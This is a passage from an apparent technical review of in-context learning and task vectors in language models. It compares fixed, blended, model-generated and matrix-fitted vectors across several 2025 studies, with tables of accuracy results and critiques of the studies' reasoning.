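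### Ordering relations

For some tasks, the limit may be the model's own ability. Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025), in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, tested whether models can infer "less than" and "divides" from examples. The demonstrations gave only direct links, such as 1 < 2 and 2 < 3, and the model had to chain them to answer a query such as 22 < 85. Queries were more complex the further their numbers went beyond those in the demonstrations. For most models, accuracy stopped improving as the number of demonstrations grew. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on divisibility fell quickly as queries became more complex.

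They also extracted task vectors from Llama 3 and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together. Vectors from prompts with few demonstrations formed separate clusters. For "less than", the clusters began to overlap at about 40 demonstrations, and for divisibility they merged after about 60. Raising query complexity had a similar effect, starting at a level of 50 for "less than" and 70 for divisibility.

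The vectors overlap more as queries get harder, but the difficulty of the relation doesn't explain this, since the vectors for the simpler relation overlap first. Dutta and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the model has reached its capacity. It could equally mean that the vectors work as they should, since a vector that summarises "less than" should be the same after 50 demonstrations as after 90, and for easy queries as for hard ones.

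Their mathematical explanation doesn't fit the numbers either. They prove that, with simplified attention, k demonstrations change the model's computation by a matrix of rank at most min(k, d), where d is the length of the state. In Llama 3 8B, d is 4,096, so this limit can't cause an overlap at 40 demonstrations. To support the proof, they trained a small transformer on linear functions with 16 unknown weights, and it stopped improving at 16 examples. But 16 examples are enough to determine 16 weights almost exactly, so any good method would stop improving there.

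### Blending a fixed vector with the query

One response to the failures of fixed vectors is to keep the vector but change how it enters the model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, process each demonstration separately. At every layer, they record the output a of the attention heads and the output m of the small network at the last token, then average each over the demonstrations to get ā and m̄. When the model processes a query, each layer computes

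new state = old state + λ₁ā + β₁a + λ₂m̄ + β₂m

where a and m now come from the query. With both λs at 0 and both βs at 1, this is the ordinary model. Li and colleagues trained these four numbers for every layer, 128 in total for Llama 2 7B, to make the demonstrations' labels more probable. They applied the formula at every token of the query.

The vector is the same for every query, but the βs also rescale what the model computes from the query. The method can therefore imitate both the added term and the scaling in Xiong and colleagues' identity, though its scaling doesn't vary between queries.

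On nine text-classification tasks, Llama 2 7B averaged 58.1% without help, 66.2% with Hendel and colleagues' task vector, 75.1% with the blended vector and 76.4% with demonstrations. The last two averages are close largely because of one two-class task, telling subjective from objective sentences, on which the model scored 52.6% with demonstrations and 73.8% with the blended vector. On the other eight tasks, demonstrations were ahead by an average of four points.

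Much of the gain depends on the rescaling and on changing every token. Accuracy fell to 63.6% when Li and colleagues allowed only addition, and to 66.8% when they changed only the last token. This suggests that some failures of fixed vectors come from how researchers insert them.

Li and colleagues also found that the demonstrations used to build the vector hardly need correct labels. With random labels in the demonstrations, accuracy was still 74.4%. When they used random labels to train the 128 numbers, accuracy dropped to 46.9%. The vector may mostly convey the kind of text and the possible labels, while the trained numbers adapt the model to the task. Li and colleagues tested only classification and expect open-ended writing and multi-step reasoning to be difficult.

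### A small model that writes the vector

In *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compute new vectors for each query. The small model GPT-2 processes the query, and a trained matrix turns its final state into one vector for each layer of the large model. They multiply each vector by 0.001 and add it to the last token's state at that layer. Training adjusts GPT-2 and the matrix to make the right answers more probable and leaves the large model unchanged.

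They trained on 90 examples from each of 20 tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Every method's prompt also included an instruction. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or vector | 31.1 | 28.2 | 14.0 |
| Precomputed vector from a library | 43.5 | 43.7 | 19.1 |
| Blended fixed vector | 43.3 | 44.5 | 17.9 |
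| Vector computed for each query | 62.1 | 58.3 | 25.8 |
| 16 random demonstrations | 55.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 |
| 16 demonstrations similar to the query | 53.4 | 55.5 | 29.0 |

The new vectors score 14 to 19 points higher than the fixed ones. They also beat demonstrations on average, but not in mathematics. Kang and colleagues suggest that similar worked problems help there because they show the exact procedure.

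The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from adapting to the query. The matrix alone has about 100 million trained numbers, while the library's vectors come directly from the model's activations. Kang and colleagues also trained one set of blending numbers for all 20 tasks, whereas Li and colleagues had tuned a separate set for each task. A fairer comparison would use a fixed vector for each task, trained on the same 90 examples.

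They did compare their method with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to its weights. LoRA reached 56.0% on the same tasks in Llama. They also give a proof that the two methods can reproduce each other's changes when their matrices have the same rank. But the LoRA matrix in the proof depends on the current query, so the proof doesn't show that a single LoRA could reproduce their method's changes for every query.

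On five tasks outside the training data, the computed vectors scored 63.4% in Llama, compared with 56.4% for demonstrations similar to the query. However, some of these tasks closely resemble the training tasks. For example, the training data included questions about bias by age, and the new tasks included questions about bias by religion.

### Fitting a matrix to the effect of demonstrations

The cleanest comparison between fixed and query-dependent vectors comes from Kwon and colleagues, who wanted the model's whole distribution over answers to match the one that demonstrations produce. They process 256 unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations and record the last token's state after the final layer each time. If h is the state without demonstrations, they look for a matrix W such that Wh comes close to the change the demonstrations cause:

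W = the matrix that minimises Σ |change(i) − Wh(i)|² + 5 × |W|²

The second term keeps the entries of W small. For a new query, the vector is v = Wh, and the model computes its answer from h + v.

A state with a single entry shows why this can help. Suppose demonstrations change one query's state from 1 to 3 and another's from −1 to −3. The changes, 2 and −2, average to 0, so the best fixed vector does nothing. Multiplying each state by 2 gives both changes exactly, ignoring the penalty on W. Two-way mappings pose the same kind of problem.

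On eight classification tasks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.5% without demonstrations and 82.7% with them. The best fixed vector in this position, the average change, scored 55.7%, and the vector from the matrix scored 75.2%. Replacing the matrix with a small neural network raised the score to 77.7%.

The gap of almost 20 points makes fixed vectors look weaker than they are. A fixed vector applied after the final layer can only shift each label's score by the same amount for every query. If it is applied in the middle of the model, later layers can still combine it with the query. Hendel and colleagues applied their vector there and scored 70.8% with the same model. Across five models, the matrix method beat their vector by 4 to 10 points.

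Adapting to the query isn't always necessary, either. When Kwon and colleagues tuned Li and colleagues' blended vector the way Li's group had, it beat the matrix method on both Llama 2 models, by 6 points and 1 point. The matrix method led by 4 to 9 points on Llama 3.1 and two Qwen models.

The method is much weaker on longer answers. Kwon and colleagues tested it on translation, summaries and school mathematics, each with a standard score where higher is better. They varied which answer tokens they used to fit W and which tokens received the vector.

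| Condition | Translation into French | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 28.4 | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Fitted on the first token, added there | 30.5 | 26.0 | 20.4 |
| Fitted on the first token, added at every token | 17.2 | 21.0 | 1.6 |
| Fitted on all tokens, added at every token | 29.9 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
| Demonstrations | 35.7 | 36.1 | 49.7 |

Even the best version for each task gives only about a quarter of the improvement that demonstrations give, compared with more than 60% in classification. The third row supports the idea of sub-task vectors. Adding vectors at every token greatly harms performance if the matrix was trained only on the beginnings of answers. Mathematics improves when the matrix is trained on all tokens, so the later steps need different vectors from the first.

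Kwon and colleagues also tested number prediction, but those results are not very informative. On their linear problems, always answering 0 would give an expected squared error of 6, and the method's error was 5.1. On their nonlinear problems, always answering 0 would give an expected error of 3, lower than the errors from both the method (3.5) and demonstrations (3.3).

### Whether a query-dependent vector summarises the task

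Unlike a task vector taken from a dummy query, a vector computed for "big" alone doesn't have to contain anything that other antonym queries share. Kwon and colleagues' method uses the same matrix for every query, so the matrix, rather than the vector, summarises the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix has almost 17 million entries, compared with 4,096 in a single vector. The vector it produces acts after the final layer and directly changes the scores of possible answers, so it is closer to part of an answer than to an instruction.

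An experiment with two models supports this reading. Kwon and colleagues fitted a matrix that corrects the word scores of Qwen 2.5 7B towards those of the 72-billion-parameter version with demonstrations. The small model's average accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%. But accuracy fell by 13 points on question classification, where the large model did worse than the small one with demonstrations, because the correction also passes on the large model's mistakes.

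The vectors of Kang and colleagues can't summarise demonstrations, because GPT-2 sees only the query and its instruction. The system's knowledge of the 20 tasks is stored in the weights of GPT-2 and the matrix. The vectors for each task may still share a large component. This could be tested directly by inserting the vector for one query while the model answers another query from the same task.
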